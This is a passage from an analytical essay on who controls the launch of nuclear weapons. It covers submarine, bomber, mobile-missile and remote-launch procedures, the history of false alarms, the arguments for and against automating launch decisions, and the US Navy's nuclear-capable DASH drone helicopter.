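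If contact fails altogether, the captain of an American submarine cannot launch because the key is out of reach. On a British submarine, the decision would fall to the captain, who would complete a long series of checks and then open a letter containing the prime minister's instructions for that case.

Russian practice is less certain. In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, Bruce Blair, an American analyst and former Minuteman launch officer, cited a CIA report from the 1990s warning that some Russian crews might also be able to launch on their own. When Blair was writing, in the late 1990s, Russia could afford to keep only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol. Others stood ready at the pier, where crews had shown in drills that they could fire within 9 to 15 minutes of an order. A submarine in port is easy to reach and supervise, but it is also easy to destroy,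 which gives its government a reason to fire early.

### Bombers and the turn-back point

Bombers are the only platform that commanders can send on a nuclear attack and then recall. In the late 1950s the US Air Force built a procedure around this. Soviet long-range missiles were about to make a surprise attack possible, and bombers on the ground would be among the first targets, so commanders wanted them in the air at the first warning, even though it might be false. *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (March 1958, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian) argued that future radars would be prone to false targets and that nobody would want to launch missiles that "could not be turned back". Bombers could take off at once, because they would fly only to a set point and then return unless they received a further order to continue.

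The Air Force called this "Fail Safe". Officials had renamed it "Positive Control" by the time the National Security Council discussed it later in 1958, according to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*, published by the Office of the Historian. President Eisenhower approved the system that year, according to documents at the National Security Archive. "Positive control" then meant one rule for bomber crews, though the term now covers every lock and guard in the American arsenal.

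The rule depends on what a crew does when it receives no message. Suppose that radio messages reach 95 of every 100 bombers (an invented figure) and that the warning turns out to be false. If crews attack unless recalled, the five bombers that miss the recall will continue to their targets. If crews turn back unless ordered to proceed, no bombers will attack, but in a real war the five that miss the order will fly home. The Air Force accepted a less reliable attack (the "always" side) in return for more protection against a mistaken one (the "never" side), and it could do so because it had so many aircraft. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a report from the period, described crews at some 70 bases and a turn-back point that changed with every mission.

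This safeguard also loosened control over take-off. Because take-off no longer committed anyone to an attack, the chief of staff had told the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, to launch the alert force "automatically" in a defence emergency. The president would decide whether to attack before the bombers reached the turn-back point, rather than before they took off. The memorandum said this could be done "without the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false, which is too strong. Crews who followed the turn-back rule would not attack by mistake, but bombers with live weapons can crash, and the Soviet Union might have taken a mass take-off for the start of a war.

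Bomber crews have to act at more points than the crews of other launch platforms. People load the weapons, take off, receive and check the order to proceed, find the target and release the bomb or missile, and they can stop at any point before release. After release, they cannot recall the bomb or cruise missile, just as a Minuteman crew cannot recall an ICBM after launch (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In 1991 President George H. W. Bush added to these steps by ending the alert that had kept bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, and crews unloaded the weapons and put them in storage. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, found no indication that Soviet bombers had ever flown a patrol with nuclear weapons aboard.

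### Mobile launchers and stored warheads

A mobile launcher's crew protects it by driving it from its garage to a hiding place, where they set it up and fire if ordered. Silo crews have no equivalent task. Commanders can reverse the dispersal by ordering the vehicle home, but dispersal takes people, fuel and time that may not be available in a crisis. Blair reported that in the late 1990s Russia could keep only one or two regiments of truck-mounted missiles in the field, with nine missiles each. About 40 more regiments sat in garages, where they were easier to destroy than missiles in silos. Soviet planners had never expected many mobile launchers to survive an attack. In one document that Podvig cites, they estimated that about 15 per cent would, which they judged enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

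Storing warheads apart from missiles adds a slower human step before launch. The Soviet Union at first stored all its warheads separately. Its first weapons were kits of parts that specialists had to assemble, and for a decade the industry that made them also stored and delivered them. In 1958 a special directorate of the defence ministry, the 12th, took over. When ordered, its staff would take the warheads out of storage, drive them to the missiles or aircraft and fit them, a step called mating. An officer who commanded a missile therefore had no warhead to misuse, and anyone who wanted one needed the cooperation of a separate organisation. This is partly why the Soviet Union managed for years without coded locks.

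The need for speed ended this separation of warheads from delivery vehicles. Ships' crews had custody of their nuclear weapons from the late 1950s, because nobody could deliver a warhead to a vessel at sea in a crisis. When silo missiles that could stay ready for long periods arrived in the later 1960s, the specialists fitted the warheads in advance and handed the armed missiles to their crews. A technical safeguard replaced the physical separation. Podvig writes that in peacetime Russian forces are physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. The national leadership must first send what he calls a preliminary command, which switches on the channels that a launch order would travel through. Because this command does not order a launch, leaders might send it fairly readily in a crisis.

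China kept its warheads and missiles apart for much longer. For decades it was thought to store nearly all its warheads in peacetime, so a strike would have begun with soldiers moving them and fitting them to missiles. That seems to be changing. China has built hundreds of silos since about 2020, and since about 2024 outside analysts have suspected that some of its missiles carry warheads in peacetime. Official Chinese statements still promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) points out that a government paper of November 2025 also lists "rapid response" among the capabilities China is building. Saalman also cites a prediction, from another study, that nuclear orders will go straight from the Central Military Commission, which heads the Chinese armed forces, to the launch units, bypassing the regional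 commands that run conventional war.

Each change reduces the number of people who must act between the leadership's decision and the launch. Storage troops no longer have to act when the warheads are already in place, and regional staffs no longer have to when the order goes directly to the launch crews. The crews still have to act, but China publishes very little about their procedures.

North Korea publishes even less. It fires its long-range missiles from large wheeled vehicles, and outsiders do not know where it keeps the warheads or how many people must agree to fit one to a missile. If Narang is right that North Korea would give its forces usable weapons early in a crisis, the handover would be the key human act, because it would happen while leaders were still talking and might be hard to undo once communications failed.

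### Launching from headquarters

The Soviet General Staff, the central military command in Moscow, had two ways to launch its land-based missiles, according to Blair. It could send codes to the officers in charge of the weapons, who would then launch them, as American crews would. Or its own officers could launch the missiles remotely from a war room near Moscow or one of several alternatives, without any action by the crews on the spot. Blair told the Los Angeles Times in August 1991 that remote launch was possible for mobile launchers as well as silos, and attributed it to Soviet planners' "infatuation with automation" in the early 1980s.

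The evidence for this is decent but not conclusive. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) draws on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. The best physical evidence is a test on 13 November 1984, when a command rocket launched from a range in southern Russia radioed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to Kamchatka in the far east. The test was of Perimeter, a back-up network for use after a devastating attack, but it showed that a Soviet silo missile could launch on an outside signal. Podvig, who relies more on documents and is warier of dramatic claims, agrees that the command rockets could reach individual silos and bypass every level in between. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) says that a newer command system, due to enter service after 2016, would send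 combat orders directly to the launchers. It is not publicly known whether Russian headquarters would use such a link today in preference to the crews.

Soviet leaders feared disobedient officers in the field, so it made sense to design a system in which crews had no part in a launch and could not start one. The arrangement also saves the minutes that crews would spend on checking and acting, and it works even if they are dead. Central control guards well against a rogue battery commander but badly against a rogue leadership, because there are fewer people down the chain of command who might refuse an order. During the attempted coup of August 1991, which held President Gorbachev captive for three days, the plotters probably had his launch codes as well as those of the defence minister, who was one of them. Several specialists made this point in the Los Angeles Times article *Several Experts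 Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991).

Remote launch meets the definition of positive control, because no missile is launched until officers at headquarters act deliberately and with proper authority. Ryabikhin describes a further check, in which permission requires codes from at least two of the three briefcases held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, though Blair's account suggests that one might be enough. The launch requires no action from the crew in the bunker, so positive control, by this definition, does not require anyone at the platform.

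The distance between the person and the weapon is similar in the United States. A Minuteman silo is unmanned, and an aircraft can launch its missile if the control centre does not respond. The two countries differ in how many separate groups must act. In the normal American procedure, one group gives the order and another carries it out, checking the first group's codes before turning any keys. When a headquarters launches the missile itself, one group can do both jobs, leaving no separate group elsewhere to catch a forged or unauthorised order.

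Launch crews add less of a safeguard than they may seem to, because they check whether an order is authentic, not whether it is wise. Blair pointed out in 1993 that the military in both countries already held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, so even a president's consent was more a matter of rules and obedience than of physical necessity. Crews still add some protection against a forged order and a little time, and on a submarine there is a real chance that they will refuse. A separate team in a distant building could provide most of the protection against forgery. The chance of refusal would be harder to reproduce there, since it seems to come from people who know that they will personally fire the weapon and who, like Forsyth, have had a long patrol to think about it.

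Positive control therefore needs people in the chain, preferably at more than one independent point, but they need not be at the platform if the weapon stays in place or cannot leave without an order. A silo meets that condition. A bomber or submarine is harder to operate without a crew, because someone has to manage it for hours or weeks while it carries live weapons and may be out of contact.

The table compares the platforms as public sources describe them. "Human acts" means the steps people must take after the national leadership decides.

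| Platform | Human acts required | Contact with command | Can anyone recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Minuteman silo | Two crews in separate centres check the order, enable the missile and turn keys together; an aircraft crew can replace them | Orders arrive within seconds; an aircraft takes over if a centre falls silent | Not after launch |
| US missile submarine | Officers authenticate the order and open the safe with its code; captain and weapons officer use key and trigger | Boat listens and rarely transmits; without a message, the crew cannot reach the key | Not after launch |
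| British missile submarine | Two officers authenticate the order; captain and key crew members launch | Boat listens and does not reply; without a message, the crew still has all it needs to launch | Not after launch, and a cancelling message may come too late |
| US bomber under the 1958 rule | Crew takes off, receives a second order at the turn-back point, then releases the weapon | Radio in flight; silence means return | Yes, until release |
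| Soviet missile with its warhead in storage (before the later 1960s) | Custodians fetch and fit the warhead; crew launches | Ordinary military cable and radio | Yes, until launch |
| Russian silo or mobile missile, launched by its crew | Leaders send the preliminary command; General Staff sends the order and codes; crew launches | Launch channels stay off in peacetime | Not after launch |
| Russian silo or mobile missile, launched remotely (as Blair reports) | Leaders give permission; headquarters officers launch; local crew does nothing | Needs a working link from headquarters to the launcher | Not after launch |

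## Why militaries kept people in charge of starting a strike

Machines could have taken over many of the launch steps decades ago. In 1984, a radio signal launched a Soviet missile from its silo, and the equipment in a Minuteman control centre can remove its own crew from the launch sequence. Nuclear-armed states have still left the decision to strike, and usually several of the steps after it, to people. A few writers would change this. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based automated response system to keep its deterrent credible.

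Supporters of keeping people in charge usually make four claims: most warnings are false and people can recognise that, people close to the weapon can refuse or delay, nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train or test a machine on, and somebody has to answer for the decision. Each claim has some merit, but none is as strong as its supporters tend to assume.

### Most warnings are false

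Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that on any given day the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, and the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks. (All three figures are invented.) A million such days would contain about 10 attacks, of which the system would detect 9.9, and about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore:

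9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 per cent

An officer who believed every alarm would be wrong about 99 times in 100, even though the system misses almost nothing. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Situation | Daily chance of attack | Daily chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1% |
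| Ordinary day, better sensors | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 9% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 50% |
| Ordinary day, and a second, independent sensor agrees | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 for each sensor | about 91% |

If the second sensor detects nothing, the chance that the alarm is real drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. The crisis row matters just as much, because the same alarm from the same equipment is about fifty times more likely to be real in a severe enough crisis. Infrared satellites can't measure how severe a crisis is, so a person has to judge that from the political situation.

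Real American figures from the period are close to those in the first row. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences in eighteen months, about two a week, at which duty officers evaluated a possible threat to North America. Four led to a higher-level conference that can bring in officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The causes were a piece of rocket falling out of orbit, simulated data in a live computer, a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles, and a bad chip. No warning had ever reached the final stage, which brings in the president.

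The chip caused its worst trouble at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. Later the Pentagon's display showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was replacing some of those zeros with twos.

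Staff at the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, the staff could tell because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The senators concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had caught the machine's error. But GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, testified in 1985 that false warnings a few years earlier had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

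The alarm of 9 November 1979 was harder to recognise as false. Software that simulated a Soviet attack passed from a test into NORAD's live displays. Many accounts blame a technician who loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that nobody could explain the transfer and that NORAD could not reproduce it. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the staff were somewhat sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm and the radar sites reported no missiles. But documents at the National Security Archive show that, eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Some of the staff seem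 to have doubted the warning while others believed it.

The best-known case is that of Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the system reported one American missile launch, then four more. The likely cause, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), was sunlight glinting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana, at a time of year when the sun, clouds and satellite lined up. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about 50/50 but told his superiors that it was a malfunction, reasoning that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) adds that the ground radars had picked up nothing.

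Petrov made a good decision under great stress, but he probably did not prevent a war by himself. He could not launch anything, and at least three command centres above his would have assessed the alarm. If they had all believed it, the General Staff would probably have gone no further than issuing the preliminary command, which readies the launch channels without ordering a launch. Soviet planners at the time assumed they would launch missiles only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

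These episodes are weaker evidence for human judgment than they appear, because software could have done much of the checking. In June 1980 the decisive step was comparing a processed display with the raw sensor feeds, which a program can do. NORAD later added programs to check that each message it sent matched the input data. Machine learning could do more. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that would compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect unusual sensor behavior. A present-day language model could even produce Petrov's argument about five missiles.

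*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* uses the 1979 false alarm to argue that a machine can only check the data it receives. A realistic exercise feeds the warning system the same data as a real attack, so an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Only someone who could look beyond the data would have known better. This argument holds if the false data enters before the AI processes it. An AI with its own lines to the radar sites could have detected that they were reporting no attack, much as the staff did by calling them. Engineers can add such lines for every failure they foresee, but they had not foreseen the failures of 1979, 1980 and 1983. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, engineers modified the program after 3 June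 1980 to catch a repeat of the error, but on 6 June the same fault sent the bomber crews to their aircraft again.

Scepticism about warnings can also lead a military to miss a real attack. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one "to be ignored", and Hart and Goldwater doubted whether the command posts could have handled a real attack while they were receiving bad data. A country without a secure second-strike capability may worry more about missing an attack. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials have worried more about missed attacks than about false alarms, which is one reason China has invested in AI to help its forces recognise an attack sooner.

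So the frequency of false alarms is a strong argument against letting any single warning set off a strike, however sophisticated the warning system, but a weaker argument for having people do all the checking.

### People at the weapon can refuse or delay

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet diesel submarine B-59 had to surface with flat batteries while American ships and aircraft hunted it. It carried one nuclear-armed torpedo. In the best-known account, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that war had begun and ordered the torpedo readied, and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, talked him out of it.

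Most of the details are disputed. Vadim Orlov, who led the boat's radio-intercept team, said it happened underwater. In his account, which the National Security Archive has translated, Savitsky raged that they would die but sink their pursuers, then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, told the National Security Archive (2022) that it happened on the surface. In his account, Savitsky came up into searchlights and gunfire, thought he was under attack, and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called him back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the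 torpedo.

Arkhipov's only public account, from 1997, settles little because he left out his own part and used the word "nuclear" only when complaining about a newspaper headline. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and firing more than 300 shells, and said that a captain in that position might have dived by instinct and then considered himself at war. Peace News argues that the versions may not conflict, because Orlov and two other officers from the boat agree that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while still submerged and then changed his mind. According to the historian Serhii Plokhy, whose account is reviewed in The American Scholar's *Nuclear Folly*, Arkhipov's persuasion lasted only until the submarine surfaced, so the danger continued there. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that the whole story depends on contradictory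 oral history and quotes a historian who thinks the chance of nuclear war was "exceedingly small".

It is also unclear whether Savitsky needed anyone's consent. In Peace News's account, the two other senior officers had to consent. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the three men had agreed among themselves to vote on firing. If this was only a private agreement, the crew had improvised the main safeguard aboard, and Moscow could not have relied on it.

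B-59 can also be used as an argument against human control, because the danger came from a frightened captain who was physically able to use his weapon. A coded lock would have stopped him without any help from Arkhipov, but a lock only prevents firing without an order and does not help if the order itself is a mistake. Replacing Savitsky with a program instructed to fire when attacked would not have helped either, since low passes, cannon fire and explosions in the water could easily have met its conditions. Arkhipov noticed that the signals did not fit an attack, and in Ketov's version he had time to act on this because a man was stuck on the stairs.

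The B-59 incident is therefore better evidence for requiring several people to agree than for trusting any one of them. It is also an awkward example for armed forces to cite, because they want crews to obey any authentic order, as Gower's reply to Forsyth shows. Outsiders value the chance that a crew might refuse much more than the services do, so that chance can hardly be the main reason the services kept crews.

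### Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack

No state has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, and the only wartime use of nuclear weapons, in 1945, involved single bombers and a country that could not retaliate with its own. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that there is "zero actual data" on what reliably precedes a surprise nuclear attack. A program that learns from examples would have no examples of such an attack, and analysts writing rules by hand would not know which signs to include. A learning system could at most report that something was out of the ordinary. Some of the most likely signs are also ambiguous, since a country preparing to strike first may look much like one that fears a first strike and is preparing to retaliate.

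The lack of data is worse for some tasks than for others. Satellites have detected many missile tests, and Hart and Goldwater describe how American satellites compared each new heat source with signatures recorded from Soviet launches. A machine can learn from this data what a launch looks like, but not whether a launch is the start of a war.

Testing has the same gap. By a standard rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials probably has a true rate below 3 ÷ *n* (with 95 per cent confidence). To show that a warning system raises a false alarm on fewer than 1 day in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 days, or 820 years, without one. They could shorten this by replaying recorded sensor data through the program, and Forden and colleagues note that Russia had built a valuable database of natural phenomena since 1983. But recordings contain only the clouds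 and faults that have already occurred, and days without an attack cannot show how often the system would miss a real one.

People have no experience of nuclear attacks either. Petrov's belief that the Americans would only attack on a massive scale was a guess about American planning, and he would have been wrong if the United States had opened a war with a small strike. It is therefore unclear why an officer should be safer than a program when neither has been tested in a real attack.

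One reason is that an officer can draw on knowledge no one thought to include in the training, such as the fact that the satellite system was new. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues more broadly that people can sometimes intuit or speculate about things nobody has foreseen, while an AI depends on its data. This argument seems weaker than it did a few years ago, because general-purpose AI models also draw on wide knowledge of politics and war. But it is still hard to find out in advance how such a model would behave during a real alert.

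A program could be trained on simulated attacks in place of real ones, as military crews already are, but it would learn the simulation designers' beliefs about how a war would start. It would presumably also have been very confident that an attack was under way on 9 November 1979, when the displays showed a simulated one. The Soviet Union had a related problem with VRYAN, a computer model the KGB built to warn when the United States was close to decisive superiority. Horowitz and colleagues recount that intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted their leaders' fears, the model's output then confirmed those fears, and the leaders became more worried.

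People in the same position would also have absorbed their leaders' fears, and some did. The lack of data is a reason to distrust any confident assessment, from an officer or a computer, of an attack that has not yet landed. It supports keeping people in charge mainly because they are more likely to wait when unsure. A designer could program a machine to wait as well, but a machine that always waited would offer little advantage over a person.

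### Someone has to answer for the decision

An order to use nuclear weapons could kill millions of people and lead to the destruction of the state that gave it. Most people think someone with legitimate authority should make that decision, which in a democracy means someone voters have chosen. The law of armed conflict also requires commanders to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A court can try a commander for ordering an unlawful attack, but it can't try a computer program.

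American lawmakers have applied this idea even to defences. While the Reagan administration was developing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, Congress passed a law requiring an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before a strategic missile defence could act. Depp and Scharre suggest this law as a model for one on nuclear use. The case for such a rule is even stronger for nuclear weapons, because a nuclear missile launched by mistake would do far more harm than an interceptor.

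Critics of the accountability argument say that a full nuclear exchange might leave no courts or elections to hold a leader responsible. A president who has ten minutes to decide, and whose order no one is supposed to veto, is not very accountable beforehand either. If a government did hand the decision to a machine, lawyers could still blame the officials who switched it on.

A nuclear war might well start small. One weapon used against a fleet or an airfield in a regional war would leave both governments standing, and the person who gave the order would face the consequences. Accountability also matters before the strike, because someone who must personally give the order knows they will be responsible for it. Officials who approved an automated system years earlier would be answering for a general policy. They could not have known which cities were at risk, what the warning looked like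 or whether the other side was trying to talk.

Dividing responsibility also makes it easier to check. Hart and Goldwater recommended that the United States keep the commander who judges whether an attack is happening separate from the one who responds to it, and found nobody in the Pentagon who disagreed. They admitted that this recommendation was based more on intuition than on study. If a single program did both jobs, there would be no second opinion.

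This argument covers less than the other three, though. It is a reason to have a person decide, but not to have a pilot in the bomber or two officers in the bunker, unless they also bear some responsibility for what they do. Forsyth thought they did, but their services mostly treat the responsibility as the leader's.

### How reliable are the people?

People in the nuclear forces have also made serious mistakes. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto a B-52, believing the missiles were unarmed. The bomber flew them to Barksdale in Louisiana. For about a day and a half nobody in the Air Force knew the warheads were missing. Several people were supposed to check the missiles before take-off, including a member of the aircrew, who instead looked at a missile under the other wing. The checks failed together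 because each person relied on the one before, and shared errors weaken a voting system in the same way.

The missiles could not have produced a nuclear explosion without further human action, so the "never" half of positive control held in that respect, but custody failed. A bomber crew can hardly exercise judgment over nuclear weapons it does not know are aboard. A scanner that read each warhead's serial number and blocked the release of a live one for a ferry flight would probably have done better than the people did, because tracking objects is dull, repetitive work that machines do well.

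In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom, a base in Montana, had been sharing answers to a monthly proficiency test. Investigators implicated about 90 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews, including some who had known about the cheating and not reported it. The Air Force removed nine commanders. The officers seem to have cheated more because their commanders treated anything below a perfect score as a failure than because they could not pass, since about 95 per cent of launch officers across the force passed a retest. The scandal still casts doubt on the two-person rule, because officers who copied each other's answers, or kept quiet about it, might also fail to catch or report each other's errors.

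Whether crews would obey a genuine order is a different doubt. Drills show that they can launch, but nobody has ever given them the real order, and Forsyth's agreement with his captain suggests that some might refuse it. For anyone who cares mostly about the "always" half of positive control, this is the best argument for a machine. It may be less serious than it sounds for silo missiles. In the earlier example of five crews and two required votes, suppose each crew had a 30 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The order would fail only if at least four refused:

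(5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴) + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.03

So even with widespread refusal, the launch would go ahead about 97 per cent of the time. That figure could be much lower if crews refused for a shared reason, such as hearing on the news that the warning was false, though in that case refusal might be what the country needed.

The stories about Petrov and Arkhipov also come from a biased sample. If an officer in their position had made the wrong choice and a war had followed, there might be few people left to tell the story. Nor do people tell stories about the nights when a lock or an automatic check stopped a human error before anyone noticed it. A clean record proves surprisingly little in any case. If ten serious false alarms had each carried a 5 per cent chance of war with people in charge, the chance of getting through all ten would have been:

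0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The absence of an accidental nuclear war is therefore compatible with people failing one time in twenty. Scott Sagan, whom the National Security Archive cites, adds that luck matters, because the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or with the most tense period in relations with Moscow. No machine has ever had the job, so the human record can't be compared with a machine's.

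After these failures, the case for keeping people in charge is modest. People are careless at routine checks, and their reports about themselves are unreliable. The record is better where staff had to judge whether the whole picture made sense, and where several separate groups could each stop the process, but that record is short and owes much to luck.

### Other reasons for the practice

Militaries may have adopted human control for reasons other than the good arguments for it. At least three are possible: older machines could not do the job, pilots and the armed services protected their own roles, and leaders did not want to share their power with anyone or anything.

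Safety explains much of why militaries kept people in charge of starting a strike. It fits the bombers' turn-back rule of 1958 and the handover to machines at a missile's launch, after which a wrong decision cannot be reversed. But when safety conflicted with readiness, militaries often chose readiness. States flew live weapons on airborne alert, and the US Navy spent decades arguing that its submarines needed no coded lock.

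Bombers and submarines needed crews whatever anyone thought about human control, because until recently no computer could fly a bomber through a changing battle or run a submarine for two months. Technical limits do not explain why American missile silos still have officers. By the early 1960s, computers could already steer a missile across the world, which is harder than starting its engine on receipt of a code.

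Some American generals have openly voiced an attachment to crewed bombers, which the interests of pilots and services may help explain. Horowitz and colleagues describe a survey by Schneider and MacDonald in which soldiers who direct air strikes tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones. They believed that a pilot with "skin in the game" would perform better, though there was no evidence of this. Other military personnel dispute the finding. Experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, also cited by Horowitz and colleagues, found a similar attitude among people in general, who lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing each make a mistake. Professional pride is also consistent with the Navy's resistance to locks. But the US Air Force, long dominated by pilots, also built a thousand silos for Minuteman missiles, which have no pilot. The Soviet Union gave its land-based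 missiles to a separate service that had no aircrew to protect, and that service kept launch crews too.

Leaders' wish to keep power explains why the final decision has stayed at the top almost everywhere. A ruler who will not let a general start a nuclear war is unlikely to let a computer do it. The same motive can also lead rulers to take control away from people further down. The Soviet leadership first gave its warheads to the KGB and later let headquarters launch missiles without their crews. Horowitz and colleagues expect that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them all. This motive does not explain British practice, in which the prime minister leaves a sealed letter and a usable weapon with a submarine captain who may be out of contact for weeks.

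The American silo crews are probably the best evidence that concern for safety mattered in its own right. A cheaper alternative has existed for decades, pilots have no stake in the job, and the president would have more certain control without four officers in two bunkers who could refuse to turn their keys. Habit and the wish for a launch method that works when the network fails may also have helped keep the crews there. Bombers and submarines are weaker evidence because they needed crews to operate them anyway. As uncrewed aircraft and submarines improve, that need is disappearing, and governments will have to decide whether the other reasons for keeping people aboard are enough.

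## Launch platforms with no one aboard

An uncrewed launch platform is an aircraft, vessel or vehicle that can release a nuclear weapon with nobody aboard and that its operators expect to recover. A Minuteman silo is also unoccupied, but it cannot move. A drone bomber could take off armed, circle for days and land again without anyone having decided to attack. Horowitz and colleagues regard this ability to patrol as the fundamental difference between an uncrewed platform and a missile.

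Such a drone could still have a human in the loop, because an operator on the ground could control the release of its weapon. But nobody would be beside the weapon for the hours or days before that. Its owners could control the drone only through a radio link, and if the link failed, they would have to rely on its software.

### The US Navy's drone helicopter

The nearest precedent is the QH-50 DASH (Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopter), which the US Navy began putting aboard its destroyers in January 1963. New sonars were expected to detect submarines beyond the range of the ships' weapons, and the older destroyers were too small for a full-size helicopter. Gyrodyne, a small Long Island company, made the DASH by removing the pilot from a one-man helicopter, which left enough lift for two homing torpedoes or one nuclear depth bomb.

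Two people flew the DASH drone by radio, according to the Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation's *The DASH WEAPON SYSTEM*. A controller on deck handled take-off and landing. In between, a controller inside the ship followed the submarine on sonar and the drone on radar. When the two positions coincided and the ship had identified the submarine as an enemy, that controller threw the switches that armed and released the weapon. The drone could not search for a target, so people chose the target and started the strike.

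The Navy seems to have deployed a DASH drone that could carry a nuclear weapon, but it probably never deployed the drone with one. The Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation's *DASH Weapon System* says that only after deploying the drone did the Navy learn how expensive it would be to keep the nuclear bomb secure aboard ship, and that it then dropped the combination. But *Gyrodyne DSN/QH-50 DASH*, a technical history, lists a ten-kiloton depth bomb as an option on the improved model that reached the Navy from 1966. The foundation identifies the bomb as the Mk 17, while Smithsonian magazine's *D.A.S.H. Goes to War* identifies it as the Mk 57. None of these accounts describes a flight with a live nuclear weapon, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Weird Nukes of Yesteryear* calls the nuclear-armed drone "in the end impractical".

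The nuclear DASH is also hard to classify as a launch platform. The foundation describes it as a single-shot weapon at first, because its designers did not expect it to survive the explosion, and a drone on a one-way trip is closer to a delivery vehicle. The Navy declared the drone reusable only after giving up the nuclear bomb. It could stay up for less than two hours with torpedoes, so it mainly carried a weapon to a submarine that a ship had already found.

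The drone performed badly as an aircraft. By June 1970 the Navy had lost 411 of the 746 it had bought. According to the foundation, GAO found that electronic failures on the ship or the drone caused 80 per cent of losses, and controllers' mistakes caused 10 per cent. Most of the control system had no back-up, so a single broken part could make the drone crash into the sea. The drone also sent no data back to its controller, who had to infer from a faint radar return whether it had responded to a command. When the Navy later fitted some drones with television cameras, it found that a drone could be responding to commands while its controller had no idea where it was.

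People who have studied the programme disagree about how to interpret its losses. Naval Gazing's *DASH* (2026) considers the 1968 rate of one drone lost per 80 flight hours unacceptable. Pappas, in *UAV Lessons Learned*, gives rates of about one per 100 flight hours in the Atlantic fleet and one per 117 in the Pacific, and notes that the Navy had planned for one per 24 flight hours. He blames the cancellation on rivalry, since naval aviators wanted crewed helicopters on the ships' decks and captains faced a formal investigation whenever they lost a drone.

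Both views have support. In a 1970 letter reproduced in the Gyrodyne Helicopter Historical Foundation's *How The Navy Failed DASH*, a Navy officer complained that surface sailors operated the system while aviators administered it, and that controllers had no simulator for practising emergencies. VICE's *The U.S.'s First Drone Could Drop Nukes* quotes historians who found that ships rarely flew their drones on deployment, partly to save them, so the controllers lacked experience. On the other side, the title of GAO's 1970 report states the charge against the Navy: *Adverse Effects Of Producing Drone Anti-Submarine Helicopters Before Completion Of Development*.

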